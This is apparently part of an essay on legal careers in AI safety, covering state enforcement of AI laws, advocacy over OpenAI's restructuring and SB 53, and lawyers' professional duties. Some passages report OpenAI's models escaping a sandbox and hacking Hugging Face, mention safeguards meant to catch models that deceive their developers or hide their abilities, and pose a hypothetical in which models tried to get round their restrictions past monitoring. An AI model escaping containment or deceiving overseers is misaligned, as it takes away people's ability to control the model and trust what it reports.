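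American enforcers can also obtain court orders. The RAISE Act's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, but the Act leaves other legal remedies in place. New York's Executive Law lets the state's attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct. Such an order could matter far more to a developer than a $1 million penalty, particularly if it delayed a release.

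Orders can also make a second offence expensive. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement, arguing that it did too little to change the company's business. The penalty also came seven years after the order, and a frontier developer would replace its models many times in that period.

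Enforcement also exposes developers to publicity and private lawsuits. The RAISE Act leaves existing rights to sue in place, so people injured by a model could use the attorney general's findings to support a negligence claim. Anthropic's warning about the FTC inquiry suggests that an investigation can worry a developer even before any finding against the company.

### What studies of pollution control found

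New York has not begun to enforce its law, so the best available evidence on deterrence comes from other industries. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed studies of how factories respond to inspections and penalties. They concluded that both reduce later violations, at the factory inspected or penalized and at others that the same regulator oversees. Enforcement also led some factories already obeying the law to cut their pollution further.

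Enforcing environmental rules can greatly reduce pollution. *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (Magat and Viscusi, 1990) estimated that an inspection reduced water pollution from American pulp and paper mills by about 20%. *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec* (Laplante and Rilstone, 1996) found a reduction of about 28% from inspections and the threat of them. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine on a mill was followed by a fall of about two-thirds in the statewide violation rate the next year. Almost all of that effect came from other mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine them.

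Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from sanctions that didn't involve money. This weakens the argument that publicity and warnings can make up for small fines. It also suggests that a new AI enforcement unit should try to win even a modest fine early, instead of sending warning letters to several companies.

Enforcement may well have weaker effects in AI. Paper mills have numerical limits on what they may discharge, and inspectors can take samples. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and the RAISE Act doesn't mention inspections, so New York will depend heavily on what companies and their employees report. The gains from releasing a powerful model early are also far larger than the savings from skimping on water treatment. On the other hand, the few large frontier developers all have specialised lawyers who will study the first case closely, so the reputation effect could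 be strong. Researchers would struggle to measure it with so few companies.

Even a large fall in violations might not mean a similar fall in catastrophic risk. A developer could send every report on time and follow its framework exactly, and still release a dangerous model because the framework was too weak. The studies are better evidence that enforcement makes companies obey rules than that the present rules reduce catastrophic risk.

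### When Washington or the office's own leaders change course

Federal politicians may stop state lawyers from enforcing these laws. A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, although StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. To block a law, the task force has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

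A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. The latest attempt at federal legislation, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. StateScoop reported that its supporters planned to split the draft into several bills after formally introducing it. A coalition of state legislators had urged Congress in June to reject it. James had earlier joined officials of both parties in trying to stop federal limits on state AI safeguards.

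A single national law could be better for safety than two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if it were at least as strict and a federal agency enforced it. A weak national law could override both and put little in their place. Lawyers in government can influence which happens, for example by giving legislators evidence from real incidents, although confidentiality rules limit how much they can reveal.

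Government lawyers can also make state rules easier to defend. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's DIGIT office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, if they are substantially equivalent to New York's standard or stricter. A developer that chose the federal standard would still have to send New York copies of its reports, and failing to meet that standard would violate the RAISE Act. A DIGIT lawyer who used this power well could answer the complaint that companies have to report the same incident under conflicting rules. The Act also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force.

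The leaders of a state office can change course too. New York's voters elect the attorney general, while the governor appoints the head of the Department of Financial Services, so one election might change the priorities of one office and not the other. Closing DIGIT would save taxpayers little, since developers pay for it. New leaders would be more likely to keep it open but stop bringing difficult cases, which requires no public explanation.

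Some of a government lawyer's work would outlast such a change. To repeal a final regulation, DIGIT would have to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. A signed settlement would still bind the company. An informal understanding with a developer has no such protection, so a lawyer who expects a less committed successor should try to get important promises in writing.

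An agency lawyer can argue against dropping a case and record the evidence and legal analysis in the file, where a later attorney general's staff could find them. But the office's leaders make the decision, and a lawyer they overrule can't file the lawsuit alone or give confidential documents to an advocate who might sue.

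## The case for adversarial advocacy

An advocate can criticise a developer in public on the day something goes wrong. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, pointed out that OpenAI was also admitting it didn't know how to stop its agents from doing it again. "That seems pretty nuts," Calvin said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's own lawyers owe the company confidentiality, so they could not have said this even if they agreed. Enforcement lawyers rarely comment on a company they may be investigating.

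Advocates also argue that companies and officials often act only under pressure, and that very few people apply it. Just four people signed the main legal coalition's assessment of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: a former OpenAI employee, two people from the litigation nonprofit LASST, and Calvin. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes the path as often neglected and cites a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the field's most under-resourced area relative to its importance. But the review also covers press officers, lobbyists and grassroots organisers, and the most valuable experience it lists is a job with a legislator or in the executive branch. The survey doesn't show that lawyers in particular are scarce.

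### What each tool can obtain

A lawsuit can win compensation or a court order, and it can force a developer to hand over internal documents and its executives to answer questions under oath. Tech Justice Law Project and a claimants' firm represent Allan Brooks, who blames ChatGPT for a spell of delusions. The group's *Amended Complaint* (2025) is against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A case like this needs a client who has already suffered harm, and that client may want to settle when a trial would do more for the cause.

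An amicus brief lets a group present arguments to a judge in somebody else's case. The group needs no injured client and spends far less than a party does, but it can't demand documents or appeal, and the judge may ignore the brief. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief defending a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data.

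A complaint to an attorney general can be as simple as a letter. It can lead to a settlement on terms that a private claimant could not get. But the office doesn't owe the advocate an answer, and the advocate generally can't appeal if it does nothing.

Drafting a bill is the slowest of the four, but it can achieve the most because a statute can create duties that no judge would find in existing law. The drafter needs a legislator to introduce the text, a majority in each chamber and a governor's signature. Opponents can demand changes at every stage, so the drafter may end up defending a much weaker law than the one they wrote.

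### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its commercial arm, created in 2019, answered to the nonprofit's board. The board had a legal duty to pursue the charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education.

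Encode filed an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting his request for an order blocking the company's restructuring. Encode warned that the restructuring would make OpenAI less accountable and lead it to drift from its mission. The judge refused the order in March 2025.

LASST instead helped to organise Not For Private Gain, a coalition that wrote in April 2025 to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both had power over OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit holds its assets in California and is incorporated in Delaware. The coalition described the safeguards the plan would remove and asked the two officials to keep the nonprofit in control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a later version of the plan outright.

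On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had listened to civic leaders and both attorneys general. It did not concede the legal argument. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the claims in one petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

In October the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original proposal.

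| | Before the restructuring | Proposal of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's votes | Approves safety and security decisions; appoints the company's directors |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost not at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 terms |
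| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The safety terms are strict on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider "only the Mission", not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as giving up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

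The coalition did not get what it most wanted, a nonprofit that controls the whole business. Commercial interests can still prevail in decisions outside safety and security, such as lobbying. The committee's powers depend partly on a 2024 document that OpenAI has not published, and shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote. The coalition also slightly overstated one concession. It wrote that the company had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. The California text only requires the company to publish the charter, which the text describes as the principles the company will use. Because the agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, the advocates can't enforce it themselves.

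Nobody can say exactly how much of this the advocates achieved. The final terms on safety are much closer to their letter than to OpenAI's first proposal, and OpenAI cited the views of civic leaders as a reason for changing course. But Bonta's office had been investigating for a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), and Musk was suing over the same issue. In September 2025, both attorneys general had also warned OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who used ChatGPT (MLex, 2025), and those deaths may have done more than any letter to make safety a condition of the deal. The advocates most plausibly contributed by giving two busy offices a detailed account of which safeguards OpenAI was about to remove.

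The courts have left the restructuring in place. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue and the judge dismissed the claims, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave useful testimony at the trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the requests as welcome but their timing and reasons as unclear. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the requests could predate the agreement.

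During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, which consists of part-time board members, has any staff to help it oversee the company. About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year.

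### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test models before release, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for certain harms. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which drafts and promotes state AI laws, helped get the bill through the legislature against fierce industry opposition. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

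Newsom then set up an expert panel, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. This gave Wiener a template the governor would find hard to reject. Wiener's office and the sponsoring groups had already introduced a placeholder bill in January 2025, and they reused much of the coalition and policy work from the first attempt. According to 80,000 Hours, developers fought over definitions and scope until the final hours. The governor's office mostly stayed out until August, then brokered the final terms.

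In SB 53, the sponsors gave up general liability for harm, a shutdown requirement and a duty to hire auditors. The audit requirement was in the new bill too, until Wiener's team dropped it to keep the bill moving. The sponsors also limited the main duties to the largest companies and accepted narrower whistleblower protection than they wanted. They kept the public safety frameworks, the incident reports and, most importantly, penalties for a company that breaks its own framework.

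The Hugging Face hack showed the effect of these concessions. KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if it injured no one. Wiener still considers SB 53 strong and told KQED that the aim had been a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

That defence is reasonable, since SB 1047 was vetoed and never required anyone to report anything. Some of what the sponsors gave up may also return. After the hack, OpenAI wrote to Newsom supporting independent audits and shutdown controls, and California has since passed its law on certifying outside reviewers. Advocates who refuse to compromise might wait years for another chance, but they can't count on a widely publicised accident to strengthen a weak law if they accept one.

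### The first public accusation under SB 53

About six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such models, meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

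OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which this model lacked. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, only indirect ones. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also quoted Calvin, who had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

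Nine months later, the office had announced no SB 53 case over the release. The accusation was not obviously wrong, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning the same safeguard after the Hugging Face hack. But the Midas Project could not make the state decide who was right.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the earlier framework. For example, the earlier framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Advocates could make the law harder to enforce if their public accusations lead developers to write vaguer promises.

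The new document still contained something to enforce, because it commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is stronger than the first because anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier.

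Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving it with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. It alleges, much as the Midas Project had, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the two statutes on its title page cover unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has found.

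### Suing before the harm happens

As attorney general, Bonta sues on behalf of the public, so he can ask a court to act before anyone dies. A nonprofit with the same evidence would probably fail at the first stage, because a claimant in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance programme that they feared would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the harm was not "certainly impending".

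A later case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), went further. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses, because the false label had not yet harmed the rest. Most people who might sue over a dangerous model that has not hurt anyone are in a similar position.

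California's courts don't apply the federal test, but state law has its own limits. Private parties can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special kind of injury. Hugging Face could probably meet these conditions, but a group that only fears the next hack could not. Charity law similarly leaves most enforcement to the attorney general, which helps explain why the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote letters instead of suing.

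Claimants must also prove causation, which can be hard even after a disaster. If someone used a model's advice to make a biological weapon, the victims' lawyers would have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack. The developer would respond that the attacker could have found the same advice elsewhere, and that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. In chatbot cases like Brooks's, the defence can argue that an illness or another influence caused the harm. Internal test results could help rebut these arguments, but claimants normally get them only if the case survives the developer's first attempt to have it dismissed.

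Losing can also make the law worse for later claimants. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but an appeal court's binds the courts below it. If an advocate appeals a case with weak facts, the court might rule that developers owe no duty to people who never used their product. Developers could then cite that ruling for years, even against claimants with much better evidence.

Companies can create such precedents too. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged the California law on training data, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the same constitutional arguments could threaten other AI transparency laws. A broad victory for xAI on appeal could therefore endanger SB 53, even though OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the training data law without suing. A good amicus brief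 from advocates might persuade the judges to rule narrowly.

### Whether lawsuits change society

Political scientists have disagreed about the value of reform litigation since the early 1990s. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts rarely bring about major social change by themselves, because they depend on other institutions to carry out their decisions. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, only 1.2% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and offered schools federal money that they could lose if they stayed segregated. By 1972–73 the figure was 91%. Rosenberg also found that legal abortions were rising quickly before *Roe v. Wade* and did not rise faster after it.

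Michael McCann reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of the campaign to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women to the level of comparable jobs done by men. He interviewed more than a hundred activists and examined what happened outside court as well as in it. In Washington State, a union won a large judgment in 1983 and lost it on appeal in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement worth about $100 million a few months later. McCann found that lawsuits attracted publicity, helped unions recruit and persuaded workers that they had a right to better pay, even when judges ruled against them.

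Rosenberg objected that activists' own accounts can't prove that the lawsuits caused these gains. McCann thought Rosenberg's approach missed effects that don't follow directly from a court order, such as changes in what people believe they can demand. They disagreed partly about method, but their books were also about different questions. Rosenberg mostly asked whether winning was enough, while McCann asked what a movement could do with a lawsuit, win or lose.

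The AI cases support Rosenberg in that the advocates' best results came from outside the courts. Two attorneys general negotiated the OpenAI agreement, and legislators passed SB 53. Yet Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit put the head of the safety committee under oath, which is closer to what McCann described. AI safety groups may not have as much leverage as the pay campaign, because its unions had thousands of members inside the workplaces they wanted to change. A lawyer at a small nonprofit will usually need an official, a legislator or a developer's own staff to act on what a lawsuit reveals.

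### Uncertain credit and bad advocacy

This dependence on other people makes an advocate's work hard to evaluate. 80,000 Hours warns that a bill can fail for reasons no advocate controls, and that when one passes, several groups may claim part of the credit. An advocate may spend years on a tactic without learning whether it works. In-house and government lawyers face a similar problem, but they can at least see whether a clause they wrote ended up in the framework or the regulation.

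Bad advocacy can also do harm. Legislators' staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours thinks that one badly run meeting could damage other groups' access or credibility. A careless accusation by a lawyer can do the same, since officials may take the next complaint less seriously. But an advocate who is too cautious and plays down a serious danger gives officials less reason to act. Advocates also need to tolerate hostility from powerful opponents. OpenAI, for example, has sent subpoenas to some of its critics.

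There are still few full-time jobs of this kind. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants without relevant experience first spend a year in work such as legislative staffing or lobbying. It also says that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse, so a lawyer drawn to both has a reason to start in government.

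## What a lawyer owes the client, and how far conscience can limit it

Lawyers drafted the subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics, and the company could have given that task to a lawyer who had joined it to make AI safer. Whether that lawyer could have refused depends on rules of professional conduct, which each state sets. Most states adapt the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). California and New York depart from the model, most importantly on when a lawyer may warn outsiders about a danger.

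### What zealous advocacy requires

The Model Rules contain no rule requiring lawyers to represent clients zealously, though lawyers often speak of such a duty. Stevens's *Defining ‘zealous representation’* traces the idea to the ABA's 1908 canons, which called for "warm zeal". Today Rule 1.3 requires only reasonable diligence and promptness. The word "zeal" still appears in the preamble and in the rule's first comment, which the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.3 Diligence* reproduces. The comment calls for "zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf" but does not require a lawyer to press for every advantage. Ohio deleted the reference to zeal because lawyers used it to excuse bad behaviour. California's rule instead uses the phrase "commitment and dedication to the interests of the client".

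Rule 1.2 limits how far lawyers can act on conscience, because it lets the client decide the aims of the work. If a developer decides to release a model and the law allows it, a lawyer who thinks the release is reckless must either help or withdraw. The Model Rules forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. The State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) extend the ban to "a violation of any law", and New York's rule covers any illegal conduct. The broader wording matters because a breach of SB 53 leads to a civil penalty, not a prosecution. A California lawyer therefore can't knowingly help a developer break its own safety framework, even if nobody commits fraud.

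Lawyers have the most room to act on conscience when they give advice. Model Rule 2.1 requires candid advice and lets a lawyer raise "moral, economic, social and political factors" as well as the law. Counsel can tell executives that a release would be legal but wrong. Candor also requires a lawyer who wants precise promises in a safety framework to explain that such promises are easier to enforce against the company. Adding them without that explanation would breach the duty to give the client the information it needs to make an informed decision.

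A lawyer who cannot persuade the client may be able to withdraw. Model Rule 1.16 allows this when a client insists on something the lawyer "considers repugnant" or fundamentally disagrees with. California's rule omits that ground, though an in-house lawyer can still resign. Either way, the departing lawyer must avoid harming the client, which could mean handing over an incident report due the next day. A lawyer representing the client in court usually needs the judge's permission to withdraw.

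### When a belief about safety becomes a conflict of interest

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict if there is "a significant risk" that a personal interest will materially limit the lawyer's work. A lawyer who thinks a client's product could kill millions of people might seem an obvious case, but the official comments mostly concern other interests. Those published by North Dakota Courts (2016) mention doubts about the lawyer's own conduct, job talks with the client's opponent and undisclosed investments.

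In September 2025, the New York City Bar Association issued an advisory opinion on conflicts arising from a lawyer's beliefs, summarised in Ezel's *When does a New York lawyer's strongly held personal, religious, political* (2025). The Association considered such conflicts rare because the rules presume that lawyers can set their convictions aside at work. The lawyer decides whether a conflict exists, and supervisors should not normally second-guess a lawyer who feels able to do the job. Public statements and membership of campaign groups don't create a conflict by themselves, but telling the client about them is prudent because an opponent may find them.

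Suppose a lawyer signs an open letter calling for a halt to frontier development, then takes a job advising a developer on SB 53. Helping the company report incidents accurately is unlikely to create a conflict, but lobbying against a bill that would impose the halt might. The lawyer could tell the company about the letter, explain that their views might weaken their work on that bill, and suggest that a colleague do the lobbying. The bar's opinion allows this, because one lawyer's beliefs don't disqualify the rest of the department. If the company still wanted the lawyer to do it, the company could consent. New York requires written confirmation of the consent, while California also requires the disclosure to be in writing.

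A client's consent to a conflict of interest is not enough unless the lawyer also reasonably believes that they can still do competent and diligent work. Someone who takes the job intending to slow the company down, regardless of its instructions, can't honestly believe that, and the company could hardly give informed consent to a plan it doesn't know about.

A lawyer's shares in the company may be a more serious problem than the lawyer's beliefs. Under the New York opinion, the test for financial interests is largely what a reasonable lawyer would think, not whether the lawyer feels unaffected. Counsel and company usually both gain when the shares rise, but their interests can diverge if counsel has to recommend reporting an incident a week before employees are due to sell some of their shares.

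Lawyers also keep some freedom to disagree with a client in public. Under the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 1997-3* (1997), a lawyer may campaign for a position that hurts a client without asking permission, as long as the lawyer reveals no confidences and doesn't damage a pending matter. This freedom means more to a lawyer with fifty clients than to a developer's in-house counsel, whose only client has a stake in almost every question of AI policy. The opinion concerns professional discipline, so it wouldn't stop a developer from dismissing its general counsel for testifying in favour of a bill the company opposed.

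### A misleading report to the state

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sends the state its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. In it, the company states that its monitoring caught every attempt by a model to get round its restrictions. Two weeks later, in-house counsel finds a spreadsheet showing that the monitoring missed 11 of 60 attempts, and an email in which a vice-president told staff to leave the figure out.

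Counsel first has to establish whether the company broke the law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) bans misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but the email makes good faith hard to argue. Counsel would then tell the vice-president that counsel represents the company, not the vice-president personally, and propose sending the state a correction. Many cases would end there, because a correction is a small burden and the alternative could be an investigation.

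If the vice-president refuses, counsel turns to the rule on "reporting up". The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) applies when a lawyer knows that someone in an organisation is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the organisation substantial injury. The lawyer must normally refer the matter to a higher authority and, if the circumstances warrant it, to the highest one, which is usually the board. California used to let lawyers choose whether to report up, but the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Rule 1.13 likely requires a lawyer to report up an instruction* explains that they now must. The lawyer must actually know what the person is doing, but whether it is illegal and likely to cause substantial injury depends on what a reasonable lawyer would conclude.

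If an executive argues that a fine of at most $1 million wouldn't injure a company with billions in revenue, counsel could answer that an investigation, lost government contracts or a shareholder lawsuit would. Under the rule, danger to the public matters only if it would also injure the company. Counsel can still go to the board when the rule doesn't require it, because the information stays within the client. A short memo with the sentence from the summary, the figures from the spreadsheet and a proposed correction would make it hard for directors to say later that they hadn't understood.

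If the board also refused, counsel would have to consider "reporting out", which means telling the state without the client's consent. The three sets of rules differ sharply on this.

| Reason for revealing a confidence | ABA Model Rules | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | To prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" | Only to prevent "a criminal act" likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm | Same wording as the Model Rules |
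| Crime or fraud | If it would seriously harm someone's finances or property and the client used the lawyer's services | No separate exception | To prevent the client "from committing a crime" |
| The lawyer's own earlier statement | No separate exception | No separate exception | To withdraw it, if it was based on "materially inaccurate information" and others still rely on it |
| The board won't stop a clear violation | If substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain | No exception | Only if another exception applies |

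Counsel in San Francisco almost certainly has to keep quiet. The misleading summary broke a civil statute, and even if it was also a crime, counsel could disclose it only if they believed the crime was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Wilks (2023), in *The Uncodified Exceptions to the Duty of Confidentiality in California*, notes that the state also recognises some exceptions outside the written rule, but counsel would be unwise to rely on one without consulting an ethics lawyer. Moving a New York lawyer to San Francisco wouldn't help, because California requires out-of-state in-house counsel to register and follow its rules.

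The Model Rules are more permissive, but the last exception in the table protects the company, not the public. It also excludes lawyers hired to investigate an alleged violation or to defend the company against a resulting claim. An outside lawyer hired to examine the spreadsheet would therefore have less freedom to warn the state than the in-house lawyer who found it.

Even the exception for danger to life fits AI risk poorly. According to the official comment, harm is "reasonably certain" if it is imminent or if there is a "present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later. The comment's example is a client that has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. A lawyer who thinks weak monitoring adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster may have strong moral reasons to speak, but would struggle to call the deaths reasonably certain.

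New York's exception for a lawyer's own earlier statements could be more useful. A lawyer who had personally vouched for a similar summary sent to DIGIT, New York's AI oversight office, could withdraw that assurance. The office would probably ask why, even if the lawyer gave no explanation. Lawyers who keep their names off safety reports to protect themselves also give up this option.

Counsel in California could resign and would then have to make sure the board knew, but the state would learn nothing from the resignation. It might be more useful to take more care over the notice of whistleblower rights that SB 53 requires developers to give their safety staff, because an engineer who reads a clear notice may decide to report the missing figure. Counsel can make the notice accurate and prominent, but can't secretly ask the engineer to disclose what counsel may not.

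### Whether whistleblower laws protect lawyers

SB 53 doesn't mention lawyers or legal privilege. A lawyer who decides which incidents to report could arguably count as one of the "covered employees" it protects. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear which employees are covered and says courts may have to decide. California's general whistleblower law is the fallback, but it lets employers discipline people who breach lawyer-client privilege, which removes much of its value to a lawyer.

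The Act also doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. The safest reading is that a lawyer who tells a superior about the misleading summary is protected from retaliation, but one who gives confidential information to the Attorney General may still face professional discipline. Outside lawyers have less protection, because changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

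A lawyer can lose their job for reporting up even when the law is on their side. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the California laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, reported suspected bribery in China to a board committee in 2013. Bio-Rad dismissed him a few months later. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million. An appeals court threw out part of the verdict in 2019 but upheld about $8 million for wrongful dismissal under California law. Wadler waited almost six years for that result, and few lawyers could count on one like it.

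Lawyers for a developer listed on a US exchange, as Google's parent company Alphabet is, have another option. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules known as Part 205, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material breach of securities law or of directors' duties must tell the chief legal officer. If the company doesn't respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The lawyer may then tell the SEC without the company's consent if this is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The rules also state that lawyers who comply in good faith are safe from discipline under conflicting state rules, although the Washington State Bar disputed this in 2003.

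Part 205 protects investors, so the misleading summary would matter only if it led to a breach the rules cover. That could happen if the company's annual report assured investors that its monitoring worked. The rules apply only to lawyers who practise before the SEC, which includes advising on what SEC filings must contain, so a lawyer who worked only on SB 53 might fall outside them.

### Government lawyers' duties

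Moving to government doesn't free a lawyer from confidentiality. In *Hell, Handbaskets, and Government Lawyers*, Paulsen (1998) gives an extreme example from his own time as a government lawyer. He learned that the president was likely to nominate David Souter to the Supreme Court, and thought that leaking the name to anti-abortion groups might have stopped the nomination. Paulsen believed that abortion kills innocent people, but he kept the secret, and Souter later joined the ruling that preserved abortion rights.

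A lawyer who reads an alarming summary at a state AI office faces a similar choice. The client is the agency or the state, not the public as the lawyer imagines it, and the lawyer can't send the summary to an advocacy group. The office does have more lawful ways to share the information than a company lawyer has. In California, for example, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass critical incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. But the office's leaders decide whether to do so.

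In 2000, Cindy Ossias, a lawyer at California's insurance department, broke her duty of confidentiality by giving legislative investigators documents about lenient settlements with insurers over claims from the Northridge earthquake. The insurance commissioner resigned, and the State Bar decided not to discipline Ossias. Legislators later passed a bill that would have given government lawyers clearer permission to report misconduct, but the governor vetoed it in 2002. A lawyer in the same position today could point to the State Bar's decision but would still have no clear right to disclose.

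Enforcement lawyers also face limits on their zeal. They need a plausible violation to justify an investigation, so they can't subpoena a developer's engineers merely to slow it down, even if they think it is moving too fast.

### Advocates' duties

Advocates can choose their cases, but once they have a client they owe their loyalty to that person and not to the cause. Derrick Bell, who had supervised hundreds of school desegregation lawsuits for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, examined the conflict between the two in "Serving Two Masters" (1976). He argued that civil rights lawyers kept pressing for racial balance, often through busing, after many of the Black parents they represented had come to care more about the quality of their children's schools. The lawyers and the donors who paid for the lawsuits sincerely believed in integration, and Bell thought this made it easier for the lawyers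 to miss what their clients wanted.

A safety group that represents a bereaved family could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer offers the parents $4 million on condition that its internal test results stay sealed. If the lawyer thinks publishing the results would save lives, the lawyer can tell the parents so. But the parents decide whether to settle, and if they accept the offer, the lawyer must help them complete the settlement. The rules do protect future cases in one respect, because the developer can't require the lawyer to promise never to sue it again.

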